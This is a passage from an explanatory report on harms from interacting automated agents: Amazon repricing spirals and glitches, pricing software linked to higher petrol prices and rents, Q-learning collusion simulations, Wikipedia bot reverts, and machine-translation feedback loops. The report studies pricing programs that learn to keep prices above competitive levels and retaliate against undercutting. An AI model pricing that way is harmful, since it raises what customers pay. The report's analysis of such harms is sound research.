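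More automated sellers then joined in, and the price of *Lauren Ipsum* fell instead of rising. They undercut one another until they were below the retail price, apparently hoping to make up the difference on shipping. Amazon's own software matched their prices, down to $10.76. Bueno lost nothing, because Amazon absorbed the whole discount.

Eisen's guess would also explain why bordeebook had not limited its price. If it had to buy the book from its rival to fill an order, always charging 27% more than the rival would protect it from a loss. Even at $23.7 million, a sale would have been profitable on paper.

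### Was anybody harmed?

The episode probably did little harm. No account of the case records a sale at any of the million-dollar prices. The sellers are the most likely to have lost money, because they could have sold a new copy for around $100 but spent weeks asking for sums nobody would pay. If bordeebook had no copy, it lost even less. The lab did not get a new copy at a sensible price that day, but used ones were available for the price of a meal. According to Eisen, the book's author was amused.

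The two programs' interaction certainly caused the price spiral, which happened in a real market, but it is only a hypothesis that anyone lost money. The damage a high price can do is also limited, because fewer people will pay it as it rises. The case is still useful because it shows the mechanism without the complications of a stock market.

That protection is weaker for things people need. Early in the Covid pandemic, The Markup found flour on Amazon that had gone from $22 to $110, and a five-pound bag of rice that had swung between $10 and as much as $60 within two months. It reported that competing pricing programs had made such swings worse, and cited the fly book as an extreme example. But demand for basic foods had also jumped, and while Eisen had reconstructed the loop behind the book's price, The Markup did not do this for any of these products. Shoppers may well have paid more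 because of interacting programs, but how much more is unknown.

The correction in April 2011 may not have ended the fly book's spiral. Kent Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, a post on a publishing blog, noted that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. It had risen by three quarters in four days, which suggests that somebody had reset the price but left at least one of the programs basing its price on the other's. The two factors do not lead to exactly $237.19 from $134.97 (two rounds give about $217 and three give $275), so somebody may also have changed one of the rules.

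### The penny sale of December 2014

Three years later, pricing software on Amazon did cost sellers money. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday 12 December 2014, during the Christmas shopping season, a program called RepricerExpress cut the prices of many independent sellers' goods on Amazon's UK site to as little as a penny, and bargain hunters quickly noticed.

The best-documented loss is that of Go2Games, a video games retailer. Its owner told Channel 4 News that the company had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59 (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). The owner of a fancy dress company lost more than $30,000 overnight, according to Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell for a penny on Amazon* (2014). Another merchant reported losing £100,000 of stock within two hours (EcommerceBytes, *Amazon Sellers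 Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*).

Estimates of the total are much less reliable. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* put the potential cost to retailers at hundreds of thousands of pounds. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p During The Amazon Price Glitch* (2014) reported that the fault had affected around 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items, but the item figure came from Feedvisor, which sells competing software. Amazon said it had immediately cancelled the vast majority of the orders. Sellers who kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses were in the most trouble, because staff there could send an order before the seller had seen it.

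This may have been another loop. Fortune wrote that the software had generated a "self-reinforcing loop", but gave no source. Tamebay (2014), a news site for online sellers, printed the full statement by RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, who said only that a problem with the software had sent incorrect prices to Amazon. The cause was still unclear when Channel 4 News reported on the fault three days later.

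The known facts fit a fault in one program better than an interaction between several. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing* pointed out that RepricerExpress was supposed never to go below a seller's minimum price, and that this safeguard failed. Two working programs undercutting each other would have stopped at their minimums. One central service was sending out everybody's prices, and there is no evidence that one seller's penny listing caused another's. The harm to sellers was therefore real but probably not multi-agent, though it could also be called a correlated failure because many businesses were hit at once through the same supplier. In the fly book case, the programs clearly interacted but caused hardly any harm.

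### Price caps and floors

A price cap is a maximum that a pricing program may not exceed, whatever its rule calculates. A floor is the equivalent minimum. Victor Rosenman, the chief executive of Feedvisor, told CNN that sellers could easily avoid spirals like the fly book's with caps and floors, and he called leaving them out "a very basic mistake" (Sutter, *Amazon seller lists book at $23,698,655.93*, 2011). Rosenman had a commercial interest because he was selling pricing software, but the arithmetic supports his claim.

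If bordeebook's price started again from $100 with a cap of $200, it would rise to $126.84 and then $160.89. In the third round its formula would give $204.08, but the cap would hold the price at $200. Profnath's program would then set its price at $199.66, bordeebook's would stay at $200, and neither price would change again. A cap on either program is enough to stop both, because the loop continues only if each program passes the increase on. The cap has to be a fixed sum of money, since a cap of "twice the average price of the other copies" would rise with those prices and fail to stop the loop.

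Which program is capped matters to the sellers. If bordeebook is capped at $200, profnath's copy costs $199.66, so if Eisen's guess is right, bordeebook would earn 34 cents, before fees, by buying that copy and reselling it. If profnath is capped at $200, bordeebook's price settles at about $254 and it keeps its margin. A seller without stock therefore has good reason to dislike a cap on its own price, and would do better to withdraw its listing once the rival's price gets too high.

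Floors similarly limit how far prices can fall. Two programs that each undercut the other by a cent will take a $10 book down to a penny in 999 price changes. The Markup reported that some Amazon sellers change a price tens or even hundreds of times a day, so 999 changes is not many. Gregory observed in 2011 that used books often ended up at a penny, with the sellers making their money on shipping. For sellers whose goods cost more to replace, a floor matters more than a cap, because customers ignore a price that is far too high but rush to buy at one that is far too low.

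A price floor also limits how far a rival can deliberately push a program's prices down. In a comment on Tamebay's report, an anonymous reader described hearing a seller on the radio who cut prices so that other sellers' programs would follow, waited for those sellers to sell out, and then raised prices again. The story is second-hand, but the tactic would work against any program that undercuts rivals without a price floor.

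The effect of a price limit depends on the software. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built an experimental pricing dashboard modelled closely on commercial ones. When a rule produces a price above the maximum, users can choose to charge the maximum, stay at the current price, or jump to the minimum. The first two options would stop the fly book's loop, while the third would turn it into a cycle. With a minimum of $50 and a maximum of $200, bordeebook's price would climb for five rounds, fall back to $50 in the sixth, and start climbing again. The problem is still current, since Hillenbrand and colleagues note that simple rules of this kind remain far more common in online shops than programs that learn.

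The 2014 fault shows that a price limit ought to sit outside the pricing software, since a floor inside RepricerExpress was no help when RepricerExpress itself went wrong. Amazon had recently added its own fields for a minimum and maximum price, and Practical Ecommerce suggested that Amazon might let only sellers, and no pricing software, change them. Doherty likewise advised sellers to leave Amazon's own alerts for pricing errors switched on. But another of Tamebay's readers complained that setting a minimum price by hand on thousands of listings would take weeks.

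Caps and floors only stop prices from moving past set limits. If two programs settle on a price well above the competitive one but below both of their caps, neither cap will take effect, and customers may pay that price for years.

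## Pricing software that raised prices for petrol, rent and online goods

The competitive price is what sellers charge when each sets the price that earns it the most profit today, given what the others charge. Sellers who agree to charge more form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. But prices can also stay high without an agreement if each seller has found that cutting its price only makes the others cut theirs. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is mostly legal because people find it hard to sustain. Pricing programs might sustain it more easily because they can track each other's prices all day and react within minutes.

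The evidence that pricing software raised prices varies a lot between markets. Economists have measured higher margins at German petrol stations that seem to have adopted the software. In the United States, tenants and governments accused landlords of raising rents through shared software, and many landlords paid to settle without admitting wrongdoing. A US government case against Amazon is awaiting trial. By the end of November 2026, no court had decided whether the landlords or Amazon had broken the law.

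### How undercutting stops paying

Suppose two shops in a town of 1,000 potential customers sell similar products that cost the shops $1 each. Some customers prefer one shop, some prefer the other, and some buy nothing if prices are too high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a standard formula for such a market. Scaled up to this town, it is:

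a shop's customers = 1,000 × *A* / (*A* + *B* + 1)

Here *A* is e^(4 × (2 − the shop's own price)), and *B* is the same expression with the other shop's price.

The competitive price in this market is about $1.47, at which each shop earns $222 a day. An owner of both shops would charge about $1.93 and earn $337 a day from each. Suppose the two shops' programs have arrived at $1.78, which earns each shop $323 a day. If one shop cuts its price to $1.60, it earns $355 that day, while the other's profit drops to $225. If the other shop never reacted, the first would keep earning $355 a day. But suppose the other shop's program responds by cutting its price to $1.54, and both prices then climb back together.

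| Day | First shop's price | Second shop's price | First shop's profit | Its profit without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.60 | $1.78 | $355 | $323 |
| 2 | $1.54 | $1.54 | $250 | $323 |
| 3 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $272 | $323 |
| 4 | $1.66 | $1.66 | $292 | $323 |
| 5 | $1.72 | $1.72 | $310 | $323 |
| 6 | $1.78 | $1.78 | $323 | $323 |

The price cut gains $32 on the first day and loses $168 over the next four. The steps of the recovery are made up, but the rest is close to what happened in the simulations. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price from $1.78, the other typically cut its own to about $1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds.

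Nobody had told these programs to retaliate. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with an entry for every combination of yesterday's two prices and its own next price. With 15 possible prices, that makes 3,375 entries. Each entry was an estimate of all future profit, and after every round the program updated the one it had just used:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (today's profit + 0.95 × best estimate for tomorrow)

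The 0.95 makes each day's profit count 5% less than the previous day's. In the example, the estimates approach $323 / 0.05, or $6,460, for staying at $1.78 and about $6,340 for cutting. A program that picks the option with the higher estimate therefore stays at $1.78. Cutting every day would be worth $7,100 against a shop that never reacted.

### What the simulations do and don't show

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. With two sellers, average profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the level a monopolist would earn. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%. Programs with no memory, which could not react to a price cut, stayed close to the competitive price. So did programs that gave no weight to future profits. When Calvano and colleagues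 forced one program to undercut its rival, that program ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases.

They concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. That conclusion now looks doubtful. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market, then switched learning off and examined their behaviour. They found the same high prices and retaliation after a price cut. But in 960 of the pairs, a program also lowered its price after its rival had *raised* its own, which makes little sense as a way to deter undercutting. Instead of testing only a one-day cut, they also calculated the best possible way to depart from the high price, and found that it raised profits by 17.5% on average. On this account, prices stayed high because neither program had discovered this more profitable way to undercut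 its rival.

A customer pays the same either way, and the study strengthens the case that interaction causes the high prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, prices fell 80% of the way back to the competitive level. The high prices therefore depended on two particular programs having learned together, not on a strategy that either would use with any other program.

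The result may not carry over to real shops. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took 850,000 rounds on average to learn, or about eight years at one round every five minutes. Prices did start to rise much earlier, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes more advanced programs that in some runs reached collusive prices far faster. Real sellers also use different software from one another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an LLM agent tried to establish high prices with a Q-learning program, but the program did not respond, and no run produced lasting collusion. People may also decline to use the software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment in which between 45% and 86% of participants chose to hand over their pricing, but it found only limited evidence that this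 made collusion more likely.

The simulations therefore belong with harms produced in an experiment. Whether anything similar has happened to paying customers is a question for market data.

### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time. The authorities had become concerned about tacit collusion and introduced the rule to help drivers find cheap petrol. It also gave pricing software access to every rival's prices, and gave economists an unusually complete record of prices before and after such software became widely available in 2017.

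Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used that record for the first study of how the software affected competition in a whole market. They had no list of the stations that had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, describe the four signs they used:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
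- how quickly it reacted to a competitor's price change
- how strongly its price responded to the price of crude oil
- how strongly its price responded to local weather

For each sign, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which is when software firms said they had brought their products to Germany.

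Assad and colleagues based their estimates on the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software. Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious new manager might both buy software and raise the station's margins. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, and its decision should have little to do with any one station's manager.

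They then compared stations with and without nearby competitors. An earlier draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed public figures. It treated each postcode as a market. The margin is the gap between the retail and wholesale price.

| Stations in the postcode | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | None that was statistically significant |
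| Two or more, average for an adopting station | Up 0.9 cents a litre |
| Two, of which one adopted | None |
| Two, both of which adopted | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

In markets with two stations, the pump price rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank, when both adopted the software. The published version also covers markets with three stations, where margins likewise rose only if all three adopted it. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose by almost 40% when every station in a market adopted, and that the average effect of adoption was roughly 15%.

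This is about as close as real markets come to the interaction test. Stations with no competitors did not gain from adopting the software, and their highest prices fell slightly. Stations whose only competitor had not adopted it did not gain either. Both kinds of station should have gained if the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better.

The timing is also consistent with programs that needed time to learn. In the 2021 draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Stations in these markets also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. That resembles the punishment in the simulations, although a simple price-matching rule would look much the same. The draft's data stopped in December 2018, so for most adopters the evidence for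 higher margins covers only about half a year of prices.

The biggest weakness is that nobody knows which stations used the software. Adoption was inferred from changes in pricing, so some stations counted as adopters may have changed their prices more often for another reason. Random mistakes of this kind would usually make the effect look smaller than it was. A more worrying possibility is that two neighbouring stations changed their behaviour together because local competition had changed, and this was counted as two adoptions. Using brand-level adoption reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

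The estimates also depended on the method used to identify adopters. In their July 2020 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues put the average effect at 12% and the effect where both stations adopted at nearly 30%. By September 2020 these estimates were 9% and 28%. The 2021 draft used three signs of adoption and counted about 30% of stations as adopters, while the later version used four and counted about 20%. Every version still found the effect concentrated in markets where all competing stations had adopted, which matters more here than its exact size.

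A critical review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), rated an early version of the study only a "weak positive", partly because it was unclear whether the stations used the same software. That rating seems a little harsh for the finding that prices rose, but fair for the claim that independent programs had learned to collude. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If two neighbouring stations both used it, their pricing decisions may not have been independent. Clark and Ershov say that they did not directly observe which program each station used, and that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the petrol brands or software firms. Drivers were probably harmed, and interaction between programs or shared software was probably the cause, but all the evidence is statistical.

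### RealPage and American rents

In the American rent cases, competitors certainly used the same software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend how much a landlord should charge for each apartment. According to the US government's complaint, as quoted by Common Dreams, competing landlords agreed to give RealPage private information about their rents and lease terms, which the company used to train and run its software. This information is valuable because the advertised rent may differ from what tenants pay. A landlord who knows that the building next door is filling up at full price has less reason to offer a discount.

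The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. It alleged that the software also had features designed to limit rent decreases and align competitors' prices, and that RealPage hosted meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information. The suit relied on both main sections of the Sherman Act, the central US competition law, which ban monopolisation and agreements that restrain trade (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Greystar, one of the large landlords involved, managed almost 950,000 rental units and reached its own settlement with the Justice Department.

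RealPage denied wrongdoing. It argued that landlords are free to reject its software's recommendations, and that the software recommends lower rents as well as higher ones. The second point has some support. In a review of the arguments for such software, Fisher (2025) cites evidence that it makes rents follow the market more closely, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. But the software could still keep rents too high when the market is strong.

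RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025 that carried no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents. It could still train its models on such data once it was at least 12 months old, but the models could not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. ProPublica reported that RealPage also agreed to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, and to stop surveying the market for private information. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the deal a "sham settlement" because landlords could still coordinate through public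 data.

Tenants did get money from a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords and property managers. The court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. State and city governments collected smaller sums, including $7 million that Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor agreed to pay nine states (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

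None of this proves that the software raised rents. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says that the settling companies deny all the allegations and that the court has not decided who is right. Companies sometimes settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

The best-known estimate of the cost to tenants comes from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which calculated in December 2024 that pricing software cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. If that is right, the class settlement is less than a tenth of the cost for 2023 alone. But the figure depends on an economic model of what rents would have been if landlords had competed normally, and the administration that published it was suing RealPage at the time. It is an estimate of an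 alleged harm, and is much less direct evidence than the comparison of petrol stations.

### Does one shared adviser count as several agents?

Suppose ten landlords in a city all ask the same consultant what to charge, and each shows the consultant its books. Rents may well rise, but only one adviser is involved. Lawyers call this hub-and-spoke collusion, with the adviser as the hub and the competing firms as the spokes. Clark and Ershov point out that cartels used outside parties this way long before pricing software existed.

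RealPage's software used data from other landlords when recommending rents to each one, so it hardly counts as a separate agent for each landlord. Where a landlord's staff approved each rent, the software was not an agent in the sense used here. The alleged harm depended on several competitors using the software, since with only one customer it would have had no rivals' data to use. But those companies were interacting through one program, so the rent cases are better evidence about shared software than about how separate agents affect each other.

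It is also unclear whether one agent or two set the petrol stations' prices. There were two if neighbouring stations used separate copies of a2i's software that reacted only to each other's public prices, but arguably only one if a central system set both prices using both stations' private sales data.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

Many sellers on Amazon's marketplace use separate pricing programs. Research cited by Calvano and colleagues covered more than 1,600 best-selling items and found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by language models, summarises later work by the economist Leon Musolff, who documented repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. It also cites research by Brown and MacKay showing that prices can rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing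 software. A slower seller has little reason to undercut a competitor that will match any cut within minutes.

In a 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, alleges that Amazon deliberately exploited this kind of matching. According to the FTC, an Amazon program called Project Nessie predicted for which products other online shops would follow an Amazon price increase. Suppose Amazon and a competitor both sell a toaster for $20, and the competitor's program always matches Amazon's price. If Amazon raises its price to $22, the competitor's program follows, and Amazon keeps the higher price. Shoppers who compare the two sites then find no cheaper offer.

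The FTC alleges that Nessie brought Amazon more than $1 billion between about 2015 and 2019. Amazon replied that the FTC had grossly mischaracterised the tool. It said Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it scrapped the tool years ago because it did not work as intended. That purpose is plausible, but a tool built to stop prices from spiralling down could also be used to raise them, so the dispute depends on how Amazon used it.

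If the FTC is right, the harm from Nessie clearly depended on interaction between systems, because Amazon would have lost sales if competitors' programs had not followed its price increases. It would be an unusual form of collusion, though, because those programs were only following a fixed rule, and their owners may not have known that Amazon was using the rule to raise prices.

Nessie is one part of a much larger case, which the FTC and a group of states filed on 26 September 2023. The case also claims that Amazon's rules for its sellers raise prices across the market. For example, the FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has removed a seller's offer from the Buy Box if it finds a lower price on another site. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that the FTC and the states estimate that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. That figure is not an estimate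 of Nessie's effect.

Amazon disputes the allegation that Nessie raised prices, and the court has not yet ruled on it. Both sides filed their latest pretrial papers on 25 November 2026, and Judge John Chun is due to hear the case in Seattle, without a jury, from 29 March 2027. That date was in dispute because Amazon also faces a trial in California, and a judge there called its planned January start unrealistic, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

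### What the law covers

Competition law deals easily with companies that agree to fix prices through software, because it already bans the agreement. It has more difficulty with programs that act independently, because a company that buys pricing software without consulting anyone has made no agreement. Clark and Ershov note that most countries' competition laws would not treat this as an offence even if prices rose.

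New laws mostly address shared pricing software. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from setting rents with programs that coordinate prices using data from several landlords. A California law in force since January 2026 bans businesses in any industry from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from pressuring another business to adopt the price that such an algorithm recommends. Two shops whose separate programs each learned to keep prices high would probably break neither law.

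Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if algorithms turned out to encourage collusion, companies accused of colluding might have to prove that their software had not contributed. Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities obtain suspect programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which nobody can do with a human manager. But the results of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that such a test could easily miss collusion. Their programs kept prices high only with the partner they had trained with, so an authority testing one against an unfamiliar competitor would probably have seen it charge close to the competitive price.

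## Bots that undid each other's edits, and machine translation fed on its own output

Wikipedia is much easier to study than the German petrol market, where economists had to infer from price changes which stations used pricing software. Wikipedia keeps every version of every page and records which account made each edit. Many of the busiest accounts belong to bots, programs that volunteers write to do repetitive work such as correcting spelling, updating links and removing vandalism. A bot needs approval for its task but not for each edit.

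Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, used these records to find out how often bots undid each other's work. They studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from its launch in January 2001 to 2010, and in some cases into 2011. They concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", and the press reported years-long wars between bots. Later the same year, two other researchers examined the purpose of the edits and found that very few were conflicts.

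### How the reverts were counted

A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page. To find reverts, Tsvetkova and colleagues calculated a hash of every version, which is a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same. If the third of three consecutive versions has the same hash as the first, whoever saved the third reverted whoever wrote the second. The method works in any language and doesn't require anyone to read the page or know why the editor changed it.

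On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while each person reverted other people an average of 3 times. The bot average was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. Bots also reverted each other back more often than people did, typically after about a month, and some pairs kept doing so for years.

These totals are a poor measure of how prone bots are to reverting edits, because bots edit far more than people. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged this. They found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and that the gap between German and Portuguese bots disappeared after they adjusted for how much each group edited.

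The publicity left out much of this. In a 2017 press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think*, the Oxford Internet Institute reported "fights lasting years" and said English bots undid each other's work at "three times the rate of human reverts". The study's figure for humans was 3 reverts per person, and the bots' average was 35 times that. Neither average is a rate per edit. The Guardian, in an article reposted by Columbia Engineering, called Wikipedia "a battleground where silent wars have raged for years".

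One of the Guardian's main examples was a clash between Xqbot and DarknessBot over 3,629 articles in 2009 and 2010. Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of DarknessBot's edits, and DarknessBot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's. But that is only about one revert per article, and two bots fighting over an article would have reverted each other there repeatedly.

### What Xqbot and DarknessBot were doing

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the count for seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They found 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another on an article. In 93.9% of them, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same article. Half of the reverts undid an edit more than two months old.

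They then traced individual cases, including one between Xqbot and DarknessBot on "Japan-United States relations", a page that automatically redirects readers to the real article. The article's title has a longer dash, and editors kept changing their minds about whether to put spaces around it.

| Date | What a person did to the article's title | What happened to the redirect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Replaced the hyphen with a long dash | The software created it, pointing to the title without spaces |
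| February 2009 | Added spaces around the dash | Xqbot pointed it to the title with spaces |
| September 2009 | Removed the spaces | DarknessBot pointed it to the title without spaces |

DarknessBot's edit restored the exact text the redirect had before Xqbot's edit, so it counted as a revert. But both bots were doing the same job with the same code, and either would have made the other's edit if it had got there first. Moving the article in September also meant correcting 24 other redirects, and each correction counted as another revert. Any disagreement was between the people who renamed the article, and even they may just have been following a style guide that had changed between the renamings.

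Links between language editions produced even more of these false conflicts. Until 2013, each article contained its own list of links to the same article in other languages. When somebody renamed an English article, bots had to update the link in all the other editions, and if somebody changed the name back, bots had to restore the old links. Undoing one name change could therefore produce reverts in dozens of languages. This probably explains why Tsvetkova and colleagues found many of the same articles "contested" across languages, including those on Estonia and Niels Bohr. They noticed that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained these links, but attributed this to poor coordination between the bots' owners.

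In 2013 Wikipedia moved the links to a central database, Wikidata, and a bot called Addbot deleted the old lists. In 20 days it reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia. The community had discussed and approved this in advance, although by the standard count it was the largest bot attack on record. The original study's data stopped before Addbot's work, and Tsvetkova and colleagues expected the move to Wikidata to have ended the conflict they had seen.

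### How much of it was conflict

Geiger and Halfaker classified the reverts mainly by the short summaries that bots leave with their edits, and checked samples against the changes themselves. Maintenance of redirects and language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. They estimated that no more than 4% were real conflict, and their more confident estimate was about 0.5%.

To get the lower figure, they kept only reverts made within 180 days by pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same article. After they removed routine work, 3,007 reverts remained, including 962 that they could not classify. Since reverts between bots were 0.5% to 1% of all bot edits to articles, real conflict accounted for roughly one bot edit in 20,000 to 40,000.

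The estimate has weaknesses. A bot's summary describes what its developer meant it to do, which may differ from what it did. Geiger and Halfaker positively identified 1,732 reverts in the final set as fights, and all but 10 were on English Wikipedia, the edition they knew best, so they may have missed some elsewhere. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and both had been volunteers for over ten years. That gave them some reason to defend the site but also helped them understand the edits. Their account is still much more convincing than the first one because they looked at what the bots changed and published their data and code.

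*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still repeats the earlier reading that pairs of bots reverted each other for years without anyone noticing. This is true of at least one pair. From April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot added links to a list of mathematicians in a needlessly long form, which would have looked the same to readers as the short form. FrescoBot shortened the links every month or two, and Mathbot put the long form back at its next daily update.

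In July 2016, two bots reverted each other in a way that did affect what readers saw. CyberBot II was meant to add archived copies to references whose links had stopped working, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II deleted the text again, and the cycle continued for 396 reverts across 15 pages. The harm was small, and it fails the interaction test. Without AnomieBOT, the references would have stayed broken until a person noticed, so the second bot probably reduced the damage.

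The remaining harm is mostly wasted edits and volunteers' time. A separate argument about Mathbot's links to redirects took two months and 17,500 words to settle, though by then people were arguing about what the lists were for. Wikipedia's volunteers had already noticed and resolved every conflict between bots that Geiger and Halfaker found. These cases count as miscoordination because the bots sometimes interfered with each other, but there is no evidence of serious harm to anyone.

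### Machine translations that may become training data

Wikipedia may be part of a more damaging loop, which is much harder to trace because it runs through other companies' software. It would work like this:

1. Somebody uses a translation program to write articles in a language with little text online, and posts them on that language's Wikipedia.
2. Developers collect those pages as examples of the language.
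3. A new translation program learns from them, including their mistakes.
4. People use the new program to write more articles.

Suppose a program translating a sentence about a river bank uses the word for a bank that lends money. Every article that repeats the mistake gives the next program trained on it another example of the wrong word. Correct examples would greatly outnumber the wrong ones in a widely used language, but they might not in a small language.

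There is good evidence that people post such articles. In September 2025 a committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic one. According to its decision, reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs had produced some of the nonsense, and newer tools such as Google Translate had added more. The only active administrator, an academic expert in the language, had been deleting the nonsense.

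Other small editions also contain a lot of automated text. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles in various languages for signs of bots or Wikipedia's own translation tool. It flagged 13.3% of all the articles and 41.5% of those in Swahili. These percentages are only a rough measure of bad translation, since people can correct a machine's draft before posting it, and the study identified bots by their usernames.

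Paid contributors have caused the problem too. In March 2026, 404 Media reported that Wikipedia editors had restricted some contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, because the translations introduced errors. Holwerda (2026), a former professional translator, quoted the report in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* and was not surprised by it.

It is also well established that developers train language models on Wikipedia. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) names two influential multilingual models, mBERT and XLM, that learned from it. Developers have also used Wikipedia to train a program that sorts web pages by language, so bad articles could affect which other pages enter the training data. But this doesn't show that any particular translation program learned from the bad Greenlandic pages.

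Cleaning up Wikipedia would have a limited effect, because a program could learn the same mistakes from other sites. Wikipedia is not necessarily the main source of text in small languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a large training dataset covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites, but most of that text was the Bible and Wikipedia's share was usually small. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that machine translation made up a large fraction of all web text in less widely used languages.

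Experiments support the idea that training on bad text makes models worse. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024), a study of Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, cites earlier work in which models trained on bot-made or template-translated articles did worse than models trained on articles by people. Tatariya and colleagues removed duplicate articles and text in the wrong script from every Wikipedia edition except English. Models trained on the remaining text mostly did as well as or better than models trained on everything, and the biggest gains were in the worst editions. Most of the removed text was near-identical articles, many written by bots, so the result is only indirect evidence about mistranslations. Neither experiment fed a translation program its own earlier output.

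Developers might not notice the damage, because some tests of translation programs also use sentences from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) compared several programs' scores on an ordinary test and on a version of it that a GPT model had processed. Most scored higher on the processed version, and their ranking could change. If machine-written text got into such tests, a program could appear to improve while its translations for users stayed the same or got worse.

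The full loop is still an inference. To demonstrate it, someone would have to find a specific mistake in a Wikipedia article, show that a developer trained a new program on that article, and show that the program repeated the mistake as a result. No published study of Greenlandic or any other small edition is known to have done this. DW's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) presents the Greenlandic closure as an example of the loop, which some commenters had called a "doom spiral". The case shows that machine translations entered Wikipedia, but not that a later program reproduced their mistakes.

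The committee was more careful and wrote only of a "risk of harm to the Greenlandic language". It also gave other reasons for the closure, including a lack of contributors and a seemingly negative attitude towards the project in Greenland. Bad articles had certainly wasted the administrator's time and probably misled some readers, but they would have done so even if nobody had trained a program on them. The additional harm from the loop is therefore still hypothetical. People also choose to post the translations, so even a proven loop would be a doubtful case of agents interacting.

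### Why counting interactions is not enough

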